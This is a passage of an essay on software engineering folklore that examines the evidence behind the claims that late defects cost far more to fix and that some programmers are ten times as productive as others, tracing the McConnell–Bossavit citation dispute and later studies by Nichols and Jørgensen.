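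Even the doubling is hard to interpret. An issue can stay open for weeks while nobody works on it, so calendar days are a poor measure of effort. The two groups also contain different bugs, and those missed in testing tended to be in older code, so something other than the delay may have made them slow to fix. The researchers also found the repairs by searching for log entries containing words such as "fix" or "bug", the shortcut that would have missed the arccosine error.

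Results like these have been slow to reach teaching and practice. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021), a post on the software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory, reported the finding of Menzies and colleagues. The blogger then checked four undergraduate textbooks, and all four taught the exponential increase. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) cites the same finding alongside the hundredfold figure and calls the practical conclusion "unchanged". *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) still lists multipliers of up to 100 as empirical support, though it treats their application to data labelling as a hypothesis.

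In *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science*, a 2021 issue of his newsletter Computer Things, Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software), describes how he searched this literature. He starts with a few search terms, skims whatever looks relevant, follows the citations in both directions and picks up new terms as he goes. Three of the better papers he found, including the one by Menzies and colleagues, used three different definitions of "defect", which could mean behaviour that departs from what the program needs to do, or a misspelled word.

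Wayne still tentatively concludes that late bugs cost more. He relies on indirect evidence from other papers, such as an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the slowest bugs to fix involved clashes between features or poor performance of the whole system. Wayne thinks developers could catch such problems more easily while planning the software. That is plausible, but Perry's analysis shows that some design errors are expensive to fix, not that fixing the same errors earlier would have been cheaper. Wayne also acknowledges that he hadn't checked these papers for major mistakes.

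### When the checkers get it wrong

Wayne's essay itself contains some citation drift. Relying on Bossavit, he writes that the IBM study behind Pressman's figures doesn't exist and that, as far as anybody knows, the chart is "completely made up". But Bossavit had only failed to find the course notes, and that doesn't mean the figures were invented.

Bossavit has made mistakes about Pressman's textbook too. In his 2016 post he dated it to 1987 and assumed that its figures had stayed the same from one edition to the next. In July 2021 the reader who remembered owning IBM reports, and who had the textbook's first edition, told him that it came out in 1982 and that the figure for errors found after release had changed since then. Bossavit corrected both points. The reader also wrongly accused Bossavit of believing that unit tests appeared only after 2000. Bossavit traced that claim to a sentence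 in Wayne's essay.

Bossavit also had to correct the NASA post. He had originally argued from dimensional analysis, which checks whether the units in a calculation match, but he removed the argument after a commenter pointed out that dollars per dollar and issues per issue are both pure numbers. The post still gives 794 × 200 as 158,000 instead of 158,800, though this barely affects the ratio of 83.

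A good example of a faulty debunking outside software concerns spinach. In 1981 the haematologist Terence Hamblin wrote in the *British Medical Journal* that spinach owed its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. He cited no source, but the story was an appealing warning against careless science, and other writers repeated it. One of them, a science writer at McGill University, later admitted having seen no need to investigate further, because the story had come from a highly respected author and Hamblin's article seemed to confirm it.

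In *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (2010), Sutton traced the story that a misplaced decimal point had exaggerated spinach's iron content, and concluded that no decimal point was involved. According to Rekdal's *Academic urban legends* (2014), Sutton argued convincingly that the exaggerated nineteenth-century figures had other causes, such as contaminated samples or confusion between fresh and dried spinach. Hamblin thought he might have read the decimal point story in *Reader's Digest*. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* recounts that Rekdal did find it there, but in an issue published eight years too late to be Hamblin's source.

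Joachim Dagg later found a real decimal error, which the nutrition researcher Arnold Bender had pointed out, in a figure for the iron in beans. By the time the correction reached Hamblin, the story had changed from beans to spinach. Dagg argues in *The wrong old narrative* that this version explains how two eminent researchers came to make the mistake, while the earlier one only blames them for it. His account is the most complete so far. Hamblin's nutritional point still stands, because a chemist can confirm that spinach contains an ordinary amount of iron without knowing who misplaced the decimal point.

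## Bossavit and the book "Making Software"

*Making Software*, the book that set off Bossavit's inquiry, has much the same aim as his own. Andy Oram and Greg Wilson edited it for the technical publisher O'Reilly in 2010. According to a description on Microsoft's page for one of its chapters, *Code Talkers* (2010), the book is meant to separate verifiable claims about tools and practices from "wishful thinking". Boehm and McConnell both contributed, and one of the questions it covers is whether some programmers really are ten times as productive as others.

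The collection belongs to evidence-based software engineering, the effort to base software practice on data and experiments instead of authority and habit. Wilson, a computer scientist who has taught at the University of Toronto, likes to compare software with medicine. In his talk *Software Engineering's Greatest Hits* (2024), he recalls that James Lind showed in 1747 that oranges cured scurvy, and that the British Admiralty ignored the result until 1794. In a 2010 keynote, he picked out an article in which Martin Fowler, a well-known programmer, made two substantial claims about a technique without citations. Wilson didn't dispute the claims, but he wanted his audience to expect as much proof as they would from the makers of acne cream, and to get used to the Scottish verdict of "not proven". In his textbook chapter *Research*, he partly blames education, since the average biology student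 does thirty to forty experiments during a degree and the average computer science student may do one.

Even so, the same keynote presented the cost-of-defects claim as a discovery, on the strength of a 1975 paper by Boehm and colleagues.

In *Fact and folklore in software engineering*, Bossavit called *Making Software* "otherwise excellent" and praised its first chapters for urging software professionals to learn the basics of scientific inquiry. His only regret was that the editors had included McConnell's chapter on the 10x claim. He also read, and once contributed to, the research blog that Wilson ran with Jorge Aranda.

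### The references behind the 10x claim

In *What Does 10x Mean?*, his chapter in *Making Software*, McConnell calls the tenfold difference "one of the most replicated results" in software engineering research. He adapted the chapter from a Construx blog post, *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, which starts from the 1968 study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant. They wanted to know whether programmers did better online, at a terminal, or offline, handing in a program and waiting for the results. They were surprised by how much the programmers differed. The ratio between best and worst was about 20 for coding time, over 25 for debugging time, 5 for program size and 10 for program speed.

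McConnell then lists eight references that he says confirm the finding. Bossavit objected to most of them in 2010, and McConnell, in *Origins of 10X*, answered him in January 2011:

| Reference | Bossavit's objection | McConnell's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sackman and colleagues, 1968 | The task was debugging | Coding times differed about 20-fold too |
| Curtis, 1981 | 60 programmers, again debugging | Debugging is an essential programming task, and Curtis calls "order of magnitude" differences justified |
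| Mills, 1983 | A book containing experience reports | Experience reports count as studies, and Mills cites 10:1 for both individuals and teams |
| DeMarco and Lister, 1985 | Loosely controlled contests at people's own workplaces | Real workplaces are more realistic, and the 166 programmers included finishers who differed 5.6-fold |
| Curtis and colleagues, 1986 | Not an empirical study | It summarises four studies, with ratios of 28:1 and 23:1 |
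| Card, 1987 | An executive report with no relevant figures | A journal article with ratios of 8.8 on large projects and 21.6 on small ones |
| Valett and McGarry, 1989 | A citation of a citation | Both worked at the organisation they describe, and the data cover over 150 people on 25 major projects |

The other two references concern Cocomo, Boehm's cost model. McConnell concedes that the first, a 1988 paper by Boehm and Papaccio, wasn't the clearest choice and that he should have cited Boehm's 1981 book. In that book, the most capable teams are 4.18 times as productive as the least capable. The second reference, from 2000, gives a ratio of 5.3 when the stronger team also has more experience with the application, language and platform.

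McConnell caught some embarrassing errors in Bossavit's article about careless citation. Bossavit had criticised DeMarco and Lister's book *Peopleware*, although McConnell's bibliography clearly cited a 1985 conference paper. He had dismissed Card's article even though it contains a graph titled "Programmer productivity variations". He also hadn't looked at the 2000 Cocomo book. But McConnell was wrong to say that Bossavit claimed the 1968 study looked only at debugging. Bossavit's article mentions that the researchers also recorded programming time.

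The list is still much weaker than it looks. Card used the same data set as Valett and McGarry, so they count as one confirmation. The 1986 paper by Curtis and colleagues summarises other people's work, and 28:1 is the best-known ratio from the 1968 study, so McConnell seems to be citing that study as confirmation of itself. Mills offers experience reports and a cited ratio. The Cocomo figures compare teams, and neither reaches 10:1. That leaves three sets of measurements of individual programmers to support the 1968 study: Curtis's 1981 experiment, DeMarco and Lister's contests, and the records that Card used.

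DeMarco and Lister's contests show a tenfold difference between programmers only if one counts those who failed to finish, about 10% of the total. McConnell does count them, and calls the resulting difference "essentially infinite". By that reasoning, the contests would support a 1,000x claim just as well.

McConnell accepts that the 1968 study mixed programmers using low-level and high-level languages, but maintains that the difference stays above tenfold after allowing for the study's flaws. A critic named Dickey disagreed, and Guzdial's *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?* repeats Dickey's explanation from Bossavit's book. According to Dickey, the 28:1 ratio comes from comparing a programmer who took 170 hours to write a program offline in machine language with another who took 6 hours to write it at a terminal in ALGOL, a high-level language. He thought only 5:1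 was due to the programmers. Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, reanalyzed the same data and got an average of about 4:1 within groups of four or five people who had done the same task under the same conditions.

Wilson probably had doubts about these studies before he published the chapter. A comment under the blog post *Why programmers are not paid in proportion to their productivity* (2009) complains that the 1968 study tested a dozen people for an afternoon and that Curtis's experiment took little more than an hour. The commenter thinks only the studies by Valett and McGarry and by DeMarco and Lister "would pass muster today", and has doubts about DeMarco and Lister's. The comment closely matches a 2009 remark that Bossavit attributes to Wilson, and Wilson made the same criticisms in his 2010 keynote. The commenter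 believes that programmers differ greatly but won't accept anecdotes in place of studies, and gives a late aunt's faith in crystal healing as a warning.

### Why best-to-worst ratios mislead

McConnell points out that Bossavit cites no study that contradicts the 10x claim, and says he hasn't seen one either. But such a study is hard to imagine, because the ratio between best and worst tends to grow with the number of people tested.

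Suppose that productivity follows a lognormal distribution, and that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the best and worst programmers in a group are *R* standard deviations apart, then

best ÷ worst = e^(0.5 × *R*).

Among 12 people, *R* is typically about 3.3, which gives a ratio of about 5. Among 166 people, as in DeMarco and Lister's contests, *R* is typically about 5.35 and the ratio is 14 or 15. The ratio is higher because a larger group is more likely to include somebody extreme, not because its members vary more. In either group, two programmers picked at random typically differ by a factor of about 1.6.

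The 0.5 is only an illustration, but it is a realistic one. Jørgensen analysed 21 programming tasks from four data sets and found that the lognormal was one of the two best-fitting distributions. The standard deviation of productivity was on average 0.55 times the mean, which for a lognormal distribution means a logarithmic standard deviation of

√ln(1 + 0.55²) ≈ 0.51.

This also makes his 4:1 ratio for the 1968 study less damaging to McConnell's argument than it sounds. With a standard deviation of 0.5, groups of four or five would typically show a ratio of about 3:1, so the programmers in 1968 seem to have varied at least that much.

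Wilson now makes the point about ratios himself, and his short answer on the 10x claim is "It's complicated." His example is an experiment by Lutz Prechelt, who had programmers write the same program in a language of their choice. The times ran from 0.6 to 63 hours, a ratio of 105. (Wilson's slides have 150, apparently a slip, since *Research* has 105.) Among those who used Java the ratio was 17, and it drops to 3.7 if the 90th percentile is compared with the median instead of the best with the worst.

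A one-off test also can't show whether the same people are always fast. Bill Nichols of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, who worked with Menzies on the study of delayed defects, examined this in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), using records from a course in which 494 people had each written the same ten small programs in C. On a single program the slowest took up to 55 times as long as the fastest, which reproduced the old ratios. But the order changed from program to program, and the average student's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart. Of the 494, 482 beat the average time at least once and 415 were slower than average at least once. About half the variation came from the same person doing better on one program than on another. On Changelog's *The 10x developer myth*, Nichols described getting the same distribution each time with the people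 "moved around".

Differences between people remain. Nichols's measure of relative effort over all ten programs ranged from 23 to 393, a ratio of 17, though half the students fell within a factor of two. Most of the spread was at the slow end, and some of the slow students may have been managers who hadn't programmed for a while. Nichols allows that an exceptional programmer might solve a problem that others can't solve at all, but he can't test that with his data because the exercises were routine.

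Jørgensen found a smaller share of variation within the same person, about 30%, and draws a different lesson from Nichols. Nichols advises managers to hire capable people and improve their working conditions, while Jørgensen thinks careful skill tests can pay off. Jørgensen also describes a study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who worked on one application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks. Per person, that is

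(77 ÷ 25) ÷ (23 ÷ 75) ≈ 10

times as many as everyone else. Not all of them worked on the application full time, so this isn't a clean measure of productivity. It is still better evidence for large differences at work than most of McConnell's list, which it came too late to join.

Bossavit concludes in his book that the 10x claim is "not even wrong" and that the question of how much programmers vary "should be dissolved rather than answered". Guzdial, who works on computing education, agrees, but mainly because none of the cited studies controlled for training or expertise. He would rather ask how the best programmers got so good. Bossavit seems right that the bare "10x" means little without specifying who is being compared with whom. But Nichols and Jørgensen have partly answered how much programmers vary by giving people the same tasks and looking at the whole distribution of results.

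### How the dispute ended

Wilson took McConnell's side. On his blog, The Third Bit, he praised McConnell for correcting Bossavit "point by patient point" without personal attacks, and complained that Bossavit admitted in several places to not having read the literature. This is a fair judgement of how the two men argued. Bossavit had headed his criticism "How to cheat with citations" and accused McConnell of "abusing the mechanism of scientific citation", though he added that he wasn't calling him a bad person. But Wilson's short post didn't address the shared data set or the references that only summarise other work. If the 2009 comment was his, he already thought most of the studies fell below current standards.

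Bossavit later took back the charge of cheating. On LessWrong he said he had made it carelessly and now believed that McConnell had used the references in good faith, which worried him even more. He has since disowned the whole article.

He didn't drop his complaints about *Making Software*, though. In another chapter, Victor Basili calls NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, where Valett and McGarry got their data, "a vibrant testbed for empirical research". Bossavit objected that NASA had all but shut the laboratory down eight years earlier. Basili doesn't mention this in the chapter, although he had written about the laboratory's "rise and fall" elsewhere. Bossavit suspected that people in the field wanted to be seen calling for better evidence but didn't always act accordingly.

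Another LessWrong user thought Bossavit was overreaching. The user argued that a handful of mediocre studies together made an order-of-magnitude difference reasonable to believe, and that Bossavit had mostly shown that the citations were sloppy. The user also thought that two bad chapters weren't enough to condemn a discipline, and that Bossavit's criticism should improve the book rather than discredit it. Bossavit disagreed with most of this, but admitted he couldn't rule out having lost his objectivity about the 10x claim.

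The user is right about the two chapters. Combining mediocre studies works less well here because they share a weakness. If each reports the gap between the best and worst programmers, they will tend to produce similarly large numbers even when most programmers are fairly similar.

### Whether debunking is enough

Derek Jones, who collects public data on software engineering, raised a more practical objection in 2021, in the comments on Morendil's post about Pressman's figures. He agreed that much of the folklore rests on bad data, but thought that showing this wasn't enough because people need something to replace the folklore. He suggested getting data from organisations doing many different kinds of work.

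Bossavit answered that data are only as good as the concepts behind them, so collecting more figures like the average cost per defect would not teach anyone how to write better software. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. He added that people could also learn to live with "we just don't know".

Jones replied that he could easily persuade people in industry that a belief was unfounded, but they were visibly disappointed when he had nothing to offer in its place. He no longer thought debunking beliefs was a good use of his time. He also said that researchers were a long way from letting theory guide them, and mostly had to take whatever data a company happened to have.

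The 10x claim gives both Jones and Bossavit some support. Nichols's records were the sort of data Jones meant: they came from a training course, and nobody had collected them to study differences in productivity. But they were useful only because each person had done ten tasks and Nichols separated the variation within each person's results from the variation between people. Fifty more contests with one task each would have produced fifty more ratios, but no way to separate the two kinds of variation. Bossavit's demand for better concepts therefore seems right, though researchers may have to find them by working with imperfect data.

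People may also hold on to such beliefs for reasons that have little to do with data. In *Folklore in Software Engineering*, Enoiu, Malm and Gay (2026) study these beliefs as part of the culture of software teams. They analysed 15 examples, mostly from earlier research, and interviewed 12 practitioners in Sweden. They define software folklore as stories, rules of thumb and artefacts that practitioners pass on informally and that shape their identity, values and shared knowledge. They class the 10x developer as a legend, meaning a story with some historical basis, and as an assumption that people rarely question. The interviews suggest that this belief influences hiring and how work is allocated.

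Bossavit uses "folklore" for opinions that survive without good evidence. Enoiu and colleagues use the word more neutrally and want teams to keep the rules of thumb that work for them. They also describe ways folklore spreads that a citation search would miss, such as older colleagues' advice to new employees and stories told over coffee. This may help explain why many people kept believing the claims after hearing Bossavit's talks. The evidence is thin, since the interviewees were a small convenience sample and most had long careers, but the idea is plausible.

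The paper misrepresents Bossavit in one sentence. Its introduction mentions the claim that the best programmers are up to 28 times better than the worst, and says that authors like Robert Glass and Laurent Bossavit cite such claims as "accepted truths". Glass did present the claim as a fact, but Bossavit's book argues against it. The sentence could mean that Bossavit only reports what other people accept, but pairing him with Glass makes that reading unlikely. The next paragraph and the literature review correctly describe him as someone who shows how repetition turns folklore into fact. Enoiu and colleagues clearly know his position, so the error in the introduction is probably a drafting slip. But anyone who copies the sentence without opening his book will wrongly cite Bossavit in support of the 10x claim.
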